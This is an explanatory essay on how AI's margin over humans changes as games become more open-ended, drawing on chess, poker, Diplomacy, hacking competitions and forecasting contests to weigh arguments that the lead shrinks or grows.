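# How AI's advantage over humans changes as games become more open-ended

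## What makes a game open-ended, and how a lead over humans is measured

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts in computer games had thought even grandmaster-level Go was at least ten years away.

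A game is more open-ended the less its players can tell in advance what they will be able to do, know or encounter. In chess and Go, players can see every piece. Researchers have since turned to more open-ended games: poker, in which some cards are hidden; StarCraft, a real-time war video game; Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal; and capture-the-flag (CTF), a hacking competition in which teams score points by solving security puzzles or by attacking and defending computer systems.

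A machine's lead over humans could shrink or grow as a game becomes more open-ended. To beat inventive humans, who look for kinds of play it has never met, a machine may need breadth, the ability to cope with a wide range of situations and kinds of play. Or depth, meaning great strength at familiar kinds of play, may be enough. The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows why it isn't obvious which of these a machine needs. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, misjudges some "fortresses", positions in which one side has far more pieces but no way to break through. It rates them as winning when even a beginner can see that they are draws, yet it would still beat both the beginner and the world champion.

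### Dimensions of openness

Size is the easiest dimension to measure. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) groups chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi together because in each, two players alternate moves, both see the full state of the game, and chance plays no part. The games differ in the number of possible positions, roughly 10^47 for chess and 10^171 for Go. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of 10^1685 states for StarCraft, with about 10^50 options at each decision, compared with about 300 in Go. In Diplomacy, *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) counts 10^22.3 possible combinations of the players' orders on the first turn, and as many as 10^64.3 on a single turn in a collection of human games.

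Raw counts of options can mislead, though. No-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, normally allows any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, so a player has far more options than in Go. But Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that a $201 bet hardly differs from a $200 bet, and their program Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Similar options can't be grouped this way in Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes orders that have no effect except in precise combination with other orders, so a program that skips similar-looking options may skip the one that matters.

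Hidden information, meaning facts that one player knows and another does not, is separate from a game's size. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). The number of possibilities is only part of the difficulty. The best move in chess depends only on the position, but the value of a bet in poker depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards, because the opponent draws conclusions from the bet. If a player bets only on good hands, the opponent can infer from any bet that the hand is good.

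A game can involve chance, hidden information, or both. Backgammon has dice but no hidden information, Stratego has hidden information but no dice, and poker has both because players are dealt random cards that their opponents can't see.

Games also differ in timing. Diplomacy players write their orders privately and reveal them together, so they have time to think but can't wait to see what others do. StarCraft players also act at the same time, but the game continues while they think. A chess clock also puts pressure on players, but the position doesn't change until someone moves. *Multi-platform Version of StarCraft* (2018) lists the short time per decision among the main differences between StarCraft and games like chess and Go, along with actions that sometimes fail or have unpredictable effects.

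The number of players also affects how open-ended a game is. Diplomacy has seven, and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) explains that its rules make it unlikely that anyone wins without help. The full game also adds free language, since players may say anything to each other in private before each turn. In Werewolf, language is the entire game, and villagers talk to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes how Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to a public contest between AI models that had begun with chess, because chess tests neither social deduction nor the handling of risk.

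Finally, players may not know the rules or the tasks beforehand. Chess players know the starting position, but entrants in a CTF first see the puzzles when the competition opens, and a puzzle may depend on a flaw in software they have never used. Canaan and colleagues mention a research contest, the General Video Game AI Competition, in which programs similarly have to play arcade-style games they have not seen before.

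| Game | Options at a decision | Hidden information | Chance | Timing | Players | Free language | Tasks unknown beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 | none | none | turns | 2 | no | no |
| Go | about 250 to 300 | none | none | turns | 2 | no | no |
| Poker (no-limit hold'em) | thousands of bet sizes, many nearly alike | cards in the hand | large | turns | 2 or more | little | no |
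| StarCraft | about 10^50 | map outside one's own view | slight | real time | usually 2 | no | no |
| Diplomacy | 10^22 and up, all players together | orders and private talks | none | simultaneous | 7 | yes, in the full game | no |
| CTF | no fixed list | flaws in the systems, rivals' progress | slight | against the clock | many teams | inside teams | yes |

These games can't all be ranked in a single order of openness. One game is clearly more open than another only if it is at least as open on every dimension and more open on at least one. By this test, Go is more open than chess, but neither StarCraft nor Diplomacy is more open than the other, because StarCraft runs in real time and Diplomacy has seven bargaining players. CTFs are also hard to rank, because their tasks are unknown but rival teams rarely negotiate.

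If machines led by less in Diplomacy than in Go, the cause could be language, the number of players, or secrecy, and the two results alone could not separate these causes. Variants that change one thing at a time are more informative. Fog of War chess keeps the pieces and the board but lets players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. From what a player can see, the true position is often one of as many as a million possibilities, and sometimes one of a billion, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). "No-press" Diplomacy removes the talking. Another variant, France against Austria, keeps the map and the rules but cuts the players to two. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* recommends it because it separates the problem of having a vast number of options from that of having many players.

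### Measures of a lead

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a number that rises when a player scores better than expected and falls when the player scores worse. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

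Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives the program a rating of 3700, which is 818 points above Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882. Stockfish's expected score per game is therefore E = 1/(1 + 10^(−818/400)), or about 0.99. Carlsen at his peak could expect a little less than one point from a hundred games, which, according to the essay, would almost certainly come from two draws.

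The subtraction is the weakest step in this calculation, because Carlsen earned his rating against humans, Stockfish earned its rating against other programs, and hardly any games connect the two groups. Even a single program's rating depends on which opponents it is rated against. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) shows Stockfish 18 at 4093 on the list for one chess variant with a shuffled starting position, and at 3829 on the list for another. The expected score also changes very little when the rating gap is this large. Against an engine rated 4093 rather than 3700, Carlsen's expected score would fall from about nine points in a thousand games to about one, and no match of normal length could reveal the change. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over its predecessor in the Stockfish team's own tests, an improvement that matters between engines but would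 be invisible against people. Elo also assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, which is not possible when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Where no rating pool exists, researchers usually report the effective win rate, which is the share of games won, counting each draw as half a win. When Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program took 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss from the game's most decorated player, its effective win rate was (15 + 2)/20, or 85%. Under the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. The same lead in skill can produce a smaller Elo lead in Stratego than in chess. Strong Stratego requires a good deal of randomisation, as Sokota and colleagues explain, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess.

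If a coin toss settled half of all chess games and Stockfish scored 0.99 against Carlsen in the rest, its total score would drop to 0.745. The formula converts that into a lead of only 186 points, even though Stockfish would be playing as well as before. Even a perfect player could not score more than 0.75 in such a game. A longer series helps to establish that a lead exists, but it does not remove this ceiling.

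A different weakness of averages over many opponents is that they can hide the few who win consistently. OpenAI let the public play its program for the team video game Dota 2 for four days in 2019, and the program won 99.4% of its competitive games. Yet Canaan and colleagues report that one human team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of such a run would be around 6 in 10^23, so that team plainly had a better chance than the average visitor. Its ten wins are at least as informative as the 99.4% figure about how the program does against inventive opponents.

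A handicap, also called odds, measures a lead by how much the stronger side can give away and still win. In November 2020 the chess engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players, after starting two pawns down. Handicaps are useful where the expected score has flattened out, because organisers can increase them until the contest is close. But a pawn in chess can't be converted into stones in Go, and it is hard to say what a handicap in Diplomacy would be. An engine that has practised only from equal positions may also play badly when it starts without a queen, so the result would reflect unfamiliarity as well as strength.

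The usual measure in hacking competitions is the AI's rank among the human entrants. Rank compares the AI with many people at once, on tasks that nobody chose with the AI in mind. But it doesn't show how large the lead is, since winning by a second and winning by a day both count as first place. It also depends heavily on who enters. A place in the top 5% means little if most entrants are beginners who stop after the first puzzle, and outranking a team of ten is different from outranking one person working alone.

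Canaan and colleagues argue that no comparison between a human and a machine can be completely fair. The Dota 2 program received the health and attack strength of every unit in its sight as numbers, while a human has to click on the units one by one. DeepMind's StarCraft program could at first take in all the visible parts of the map at once, while humans have to move a camera. Any measure of a lead over humans therefore reflects a mix of judgement, reflexes and interface. This need not matter to someone who only wants to know who would win, but it makes the reasons for a win harder to identify.

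### Self-play and simulators

Many of the strongest game programs learnt by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. Brown and Sandholm describe the process for Pluribus. The program starts by playing at random. After each practice hand, it works out how much better or worse the alternatives to its decisions would have done, and shifts towards those that would have done better. Its opponent is always an earlier or current version of itself, so the opposition improves as it does, and it needs no human games. The method does need a simulator, a program that reproduces the game exactly and fast enough for millions of practice games. With a simulator, training can be inexpensive. Pluribus computed its core strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, and Sokota and colleagues trained their Stratego program for a few thousand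 dollars.

Some kinds of openness, such as dice, face-down cards and simultaneous orders, are easy to simulate. It is much less clear how to simulate a suspicious human ally's reaction to a promise, or a security puzzle that its author has not yet published. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Self-play may also prepare a program poorly for inventive opponents, because it practises only against the kinds of play that its copies come up with. Canaan and colleagues relay a warning from the researcher Mike Cook, who thought that the Dota 2 program might go wrong in situations that had never arisen in its self-play, such as unusual line-ups of characters.

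### What equilibrium play guarantees

For some games, theory provides a strategy that protects a player completely against inventive opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will lose every round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. A player who picks each of the three at random, with equal probability, gives the opponent no pattern to exploit. Whatever the opponent throws, the random player wins a third of the time, draws a third and loses a third, for an average score of zero. This is called an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it secures the value of the game on average no matter what the opponent does. Such strategies exist in every finite game of this type, including chess and two-player poker. A player who follows one cannot lose on average, as long as neither side has a built-in advantage or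 the players take turns having it.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player breaks even on average, even against someone who always plays rock. In richer games, it profits from opponents' mistakes, though less than a player who set out to punish those particular mistakes would. A program that plays this way may therefore beat weak players by a smaller margin than its skill would allow.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the average loss, relative to equilibrium play, against the best possible counter-strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round. The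 player's strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, compared with 1 for always playing rock and 0 for choosing each move at random with equal probability.

Exploitability is the measure most directly relevant to creative opposition, because it assumes an opponent who has already found the best line of attack. Schmid and colleagues could compute it only in small games. In a game the size of Go or no-limit poker, researchers can at best build a strong attacker and see how much it wins. This gives only a minimum for the exploitability, because a better attacker might win more.

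Real systems only approximate an equilibrium. The average strategy of counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard self-play method for poker, provably approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. However, the guaranteed limit on its distance from equilibrium shrinks only with the square root of the number of practice rounds, so halving that limit takes four times as many rounds. Programs for large games also simplify the game by preparing for only some of the possible moves. Pluribus, for example, may have prepared for bets of $100 and $200 but not $150, so it has to work out a reply to a $150 bet during play.

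An equilibrium strategy has all the breadth that the game demands, in the sense that it is a complete plan with an adequate answer to everything the opponent could try. Its guarantee is therefore not a point in favour of depth over breadth, even though a player who has it need not be as imaginative as the opponent. A machine that approximates an equilibrium may have excellent answers in positions that came up often in its training and poor ones in positions that it rarely saw. Its rating and win rate would look excellent until somebody steered the game into one of those rare positions.

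The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) stresses that the "unbeatability" of equilibrium play applies only to two-player zero-sum games. With more players, an equilibrium still exists as a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. But a player can follow an exact equilibrium strategy and still lose, as Facebook AI notes in its account of Pluribus.

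Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any arrangement that spaces them 120 degrees apart is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Suppose one player chooses the equilibrium with spots at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and takes 0, another chooses 10, 130 and 250 and takes 130, and the last chooses 100, 220 and 340 and takes 340. Each has played a part in an equilibrium, but the first and last players are only 20 degrees apart. This mismatch cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

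Computing an equilibrium is also much harder with more players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) extends the definition of exploitability to any number of players, but the methods that find exact equilibria do not scale to large games, and the methods that scale are not guaranteed to find one. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats elite humans in practice, rather than one that meets a particular theoretical target, and Pluribus achieved this. Poker rules forbid players to team up, but Diplomacy is built around alliances, so an inventive opponent there can also beat a machine by persuading its neighbours to attack it.

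## The view that the lead shrinks as games open up

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt it would gain a comparable lead in running a company or a country, where plans take years to produce results and depend on many unpredictable people. By their standard, chess is a short-term task, and a weekend hacking competition would be one too. Their argument concerns long horizons and large numbers of players, so it doesn't predict a small lead in every game more open than chess.

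The case for this view has four premises. Events far in the future are chaotic, so nobody can predict them well. Extra skill adds little once a plan reaches that far. Practice is scarce, because each attempt takes years and nobody can replay it. And people have colleagues and AI tools of their own, so an AI never competes against an unaided person.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think chess is unusual in how much human limitations hurt performance. They argue that in many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, people are already close to the lowest achievable error, and most of the error that remains comes from chance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially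 if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interest, a claim that experiments have since begun to test. A guide on their website, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

### Chaos and the value of extra skill

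In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow quickly into large errors about the future. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors double every three days. An initial error e then grows to e × 2^(t/3) after t days. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches E, it lasts for

t = 3 × log₂(E/e) days

Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately divides e by 1,000, which adds 3 × log₂(1,000), or about 30 days, to the forecast. A millionfold improvement would add only about 60 days.

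Barak and Edelman use the example of weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods. The advantage fades as the forecast reaches further ahead, until a rule of thumb does just as well. They expect the same in company strategy and politics. Their argument depends heavily on how soon the advantage fades in those areas, which is an open question. If errors doubled every three years rather than every three days, the thousandfold improvement would extend forecasts by 30 years.

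Chess shows that unpredictability alone doesn't make skill worthless. With about 35 options per turn, there are roughly 10^31 ways to play the next ten moves on each side, more than any program examines. Although the weaker player can't foresee the stronger player's moves, the winner is predictable because the stronger player chooses slightly better turn after turn.

Barak and Edelman could answer that a chess move always has the effect on the board that the player intended, whereas in business and war luck also affects the outcome. Luck limits how often the better player wins a single round, but it averages out over many rounds. A player with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent rounds will win more than half of them about 89% of the time. Small returns to skill can therefore still produce a large lead in a contest made up of many decisions. They are a better reason to expect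 a small lead when a few big decisions determine the result.

An agent that can act also has less need to predict. Suppose that in the example above it can measure the system every three days and push it back on course. The error then never exceeds twice the measurement error, however long the process runs, and the agent never looks more than three days ahead. An agent that cannot forecast far ahead may therefore still achieve its goals if it has enough influence to correct the drift. However, some decisions, such as starting a war, are hard to correct afterwards.

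Barak and Edelman argue that leadership rewards intelligence less than other work does, citing scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, around 3 standard deviations above average. But executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 at the smallest, which counts against their argument. The scores also show only who gets the job, not how much better a far more capable candidate would do it.

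### Practice, teams and tools

The premise about practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% risk per step, about 35% of attempts get through ten steps, but only about 1 in 38,000 get through a hundred. Chess programs avoid this problem because they can return to a position and try something else millions of times. Nobody can do that with a company, because there is no simulator for one.

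But humans also get little feedback on long-term strategies. A chief executive sees the results of only a handful in a career. Scarce feedback makes both humans and AI worse, and it narrows AI's lead only if humans learn more from the same amount. Barak and Edelman themselves expect developers to train powerful systems mainly on short tasks and then use them over longer periods, so the lead depends on how well skill at short tasks carries over to long ones.

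The premise about teams and tools supports much of the rest of the argument. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect little difference between the two firms. An AI adviser can propose a step, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and humans can check whether it worked. People can also check reasoning they could never have produced, just as undergraduates learn quantum mechanics without discovering it themselves. The all-AI firm would have a real advantage only if the best strategies were like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by a tree of moves and replies too large for any person to check. Barak and Edelman think such strategies rarely work in a chaotic world.

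According to a footnote in their own essay, a human working with a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer contributed anything. Tools keep people competitive only as long as people add something to the tools, and whether they do may vary from person to person. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, found in a pilot on a real-money prediction market that the value of pairing people with AI depended on the people's abilities.

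### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting is a good test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim because events eventually show whose forecasts were right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten writes that if AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about other skills too. If it keeps improving, he writes, it could do the same at other skills.

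The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between AI bots and ten professional forecasters, its "Pros". In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of them, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and combined their forecasts into one, mostly by taking the median. It combined the Pros' forecasts in the same way. When the two teams are compared, a score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

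| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the closest result in the contest so far. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, though this doesn't prove they are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The best individual humans also remain ahead of the best individual bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, though nine had done so in spring.

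Results elsewhere are more favourable to AI but harder to interpret. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions, open to humans and bots. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, and by September Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) had reported the first AI victory. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions. The bot that came third in spring had fallen to about 40th when Alexander checked partway through the summer cup.

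ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. It uses Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected parity for late 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026, slightly earlier than projected.

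But the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with humans as they performed in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

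Another problem is that half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and contestants, including the superforecasters, could see the probability given by the platform's users. Parity on these questions is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than it first appears. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against these market prices and found that 442 did clearly worse, while none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index when they weren't given the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 when they were given the price, but would have scored about 70.9 by repeating it.

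The Metaculus contest is therefore the better guide. It is also more like the contest Barak and Edelman had in mind than it first appears, because the top human forecasters already use AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they use it to find information and supplement their analysis. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had supposed, because a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. To answer a single question, one system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents.

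Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained humans without clearly passing them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction could still fail, because the bots closed almost the whole gap within about a year, and two seasons with the gap near zero are too few to show whether they will level off there or overtake humans.

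### How much room is left above the best humans

Daniel Reeves thinks that forecasters are close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. He co-wrote a 2010 study which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep matches even, which makes them unusually hard to predict. The markets' advantage over an uninformed guess was about 0.04 Brier points in sport, compared with about 0.13 for the Pros on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics.

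Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%. He makes three rough estimates of the ceiling by assuming that AI will improve on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. If a market stands at 50% on an event that will happen, the AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62% at the three ceilings. Although Alexander expects Narayanan and Kapoor to be wrong, his rough estimates still give AI a much smaller lead than it has in chess.

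An AI can still earn a lot from a small edge if it uses it often enough. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to research one. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because his program had already taken most of the easy money and similar programs were now competing for the rest.

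Choosing a strategy also requires forecasting what would happen if one acted in a certain way. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that in November experts still ranked AI below top superforecasters. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what difference it makes.

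## The view that the lead grows as games open up

Some writers on AI think that machines could lead humans by much more in games that are more open-ended than chess, which they think is closer to tic-tac-toe than it looks. Tic-tac-toe players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a child can learn to play perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so the child can draw with any machine, however capable.

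Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well understood. He was commenting on *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an essay that draws lessons about future AI from chess programs. He gave tic-tac-toe as one extreme, since a superintelligence couldn't beat a short computer program at it. The other extreme was a war between modern Russia and the whole world of the eleventh century, which Russia would easily win with tanks. Yudkowsky put chess between the two, but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

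The same argument came up in the discussion of titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an essay about how many extra pieces a weak player needs to beat Stockfish. One commenter pointed out that even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could only draw at tic-tac-toe, and suspected that chess might also have a level of skill beyond which nearly every game is a draw. But the commenter compared humans in real life to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules.

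### The steps of the argument

According to this argument, every game has a ceiling at perfect play, beyond which extra skill doesn't help. The best humans are further below this ceiling in games with more positions and options. Machines don't share the limits of human brains, so they can get closer to perfect play, and their lead grows as games become more open-ended.

The idea of a ceiling is clear enough in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but less clear in a game like Diplomacy, where the best move depends on what six other people will agree to.

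The claim about human play depends on more than the number of positions. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of a trillion, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A child can play this perfectly by leaving a multiple of four whenever possible. The online article *Rich domain* therefore requires irregularity as well as size. It defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search all of the best strategies and can't easily prove that some outcome is impossible.

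It is also hard for players to judge how much better than them someone could play. In Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player called Mr. Humman believes he has learnt every important idea in chess and can't imagine how anyone could play better, except by playing faster. A visiting International Master then beats him easily while editing an essay and playing two other games. Mr. Humman doesn't see what went wrong, because seeing it would take some of the skill he lacks.

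The Master tells Mr. Humman that Humman surely knows many things the Master doesn't, but that none of them would help in a chess game, because the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth". This counts against the view that openness favours the stronger player, because in a wider game the weaker player is more likely to know something useful that the stronger one has missed.

Another commenter objected in a reply to Yudkowsky, thinking it at least as likely that extra intelligence runs into diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain than in a simple one. The example of Russia depends on Russia's factories and infrastructure. If 200 people arrived in the eleventh century with only modern knowledge, it isn't obvious that they would conquer anything. Yudkowsky himself noted that the two populations belong to the same species, so the example shows how much accumulated technology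 is worth but is little evidence of how far a more intelligent player would get from an equal start.

### Room above human play and the lead attained

The argument can confuse the gap between human play and the best possible play with how much of that gap a particular machine has closed. The machine's lead is the size of the gap multiplied by the fraction it has closed. Today's machines can therefore have a smaller lead in a game than they have in chess, even if the game's gap is much larger.

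The forum post *shortform 2* estimates the Elo rating of a perfect chess player to gauge how much room for improvement the game has. One method uses draws, which become more common as players get stronger. If that trend continued in a straight line, all games would be drawn at a rating of about 5,237. Another method uses a 2013 study in which the chess engine Houdini gained about 66 points for each additional half-move it looked ahead. Extending this to 80 half-moves, by which point most games are over, gives a rating of 6,872.

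A further method sets an upper limit. Imagine a player who chooses at random among three sensible moves each turn, and suppose that only one of the three preserves a draw. The player's chance of choosing correctly 40 times in a row is (1/3)^40. Since a draw is worth half a point, the expected score against a perfect opponent is at least

E = 0.5 × (1/3)^40 ≈ 4 × 10^(−20)

By the Elo formula, the perfect player can be rated at most about 7,750 points above the random player. Carlsen is almost certainly better than the random player, so adding this gap to his record rating of 2882 gives an upper limit of about 10,600 for the perfect player's rating.

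| Method | Rating of perfect play | Room above Carlsen's record | Share covered by Stockfish's 818-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in draws | at least 5,237 | at least 2,355 | at most a third |
| Trend in search depth | about 6,872 | about 3,990 | about a fifth |
| Random sensible moves | at most 10,600 | at most 7,700 | at least a tenth |

These figures are very rough. Games between engines average about 64 moves, and using 64 instead of 40 raises the second estimate to about 10,000 and the third to about 15,200. The ratings also come from different groups of players.

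"Perfect play" is ambiguous too. If chess is a draw with best play, a player who picks at random among the drawing moves will never lose from the starting position, but will often end up in slightly worse positions and let Stockfish draw easily. The developer of one strong engine, replying to the post, thought that a player who chose the moves that gave Stockfish the most trouble could rate thousands of points higher against it. How far play can improve beyond the human level therefore depends partly on the opponent.

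Even so, the estimates show that a machine can have a smaller lead in a game with more room above human play. Suppose a more open game has twice the room that the second estimate gives for chess, or about 8,000 points. A machine that had covered a twentieth of it would lead by about 400 points, half of Stockfish's lead over Carlsen.

Much of the disagreement with the opposite view is about whether the room to improve on human performance matters more than the share of that room machines can cover. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is much room in forecasting, arguing that people are already close to the lowest achievable error. Barak and Edelman argue that nobody can practise running a company millions of times, so machines might cover only a small share of the room, however large it is. Better training methods could overcome the lack of practice, but they couldn't lower the minimum achievable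 error.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives several reasons to expect machines to keep improving after they reach human level. The width of the birth canal limits the size of human brains, for example, while developers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also points to Go, where machines went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within about a year. If human skill were close to the limit of what is possible, progress should have slowed at that level.

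But Go programs could practice in a simulator. Forecasting has no simulator, and bots have matched professional forecasters but not clearly surpassed them. If AI quickly surpasses humans in one game, that is good evidence that the game has room for play above human level, but weaker evidence about games in which practice is scarce.

The first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also discusses whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects to the book's repeated analogies with chess, which it considers a poor model. It argues that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly. But a machine without perfect control can still have a large lead over people with much less control. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of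 Artificial Superintelligence?* similarly argues that prediction has real limits, but that humans aren't necessarily close to them.

### Length, speed and unnoticed weaknesses

Longer contests can favour the stronger player because small advantages add up. In the discussion of titotal's essay, the writer Gwern predicted that extra material would help a weaker player less in Go than in chess. Go has a larger board and longer games, so the stronger player has more chances to recover from a bad start by making slightly better moves.

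A simple model shows how much length matters. Suppose the quality of each player's decisions varies randomly, the player with the higher total quality wins, and the stronger player's average lead per decision is a tenth of the standard deviation of that lead. Over n decisions, the stronger player's expected total lead grows in proportion to n, but the random variation in it grows only in proportion to √n. The stronger player therefore wins about 69% of contests with 25 decisions, 84% of those with 100, and 98% of those with 400.

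The model assumes that no single decision settles the contest, which is often false in chess, where one blunder can lose the game. A long contest can also contain few decisions, in which case its length does little to help the better player.

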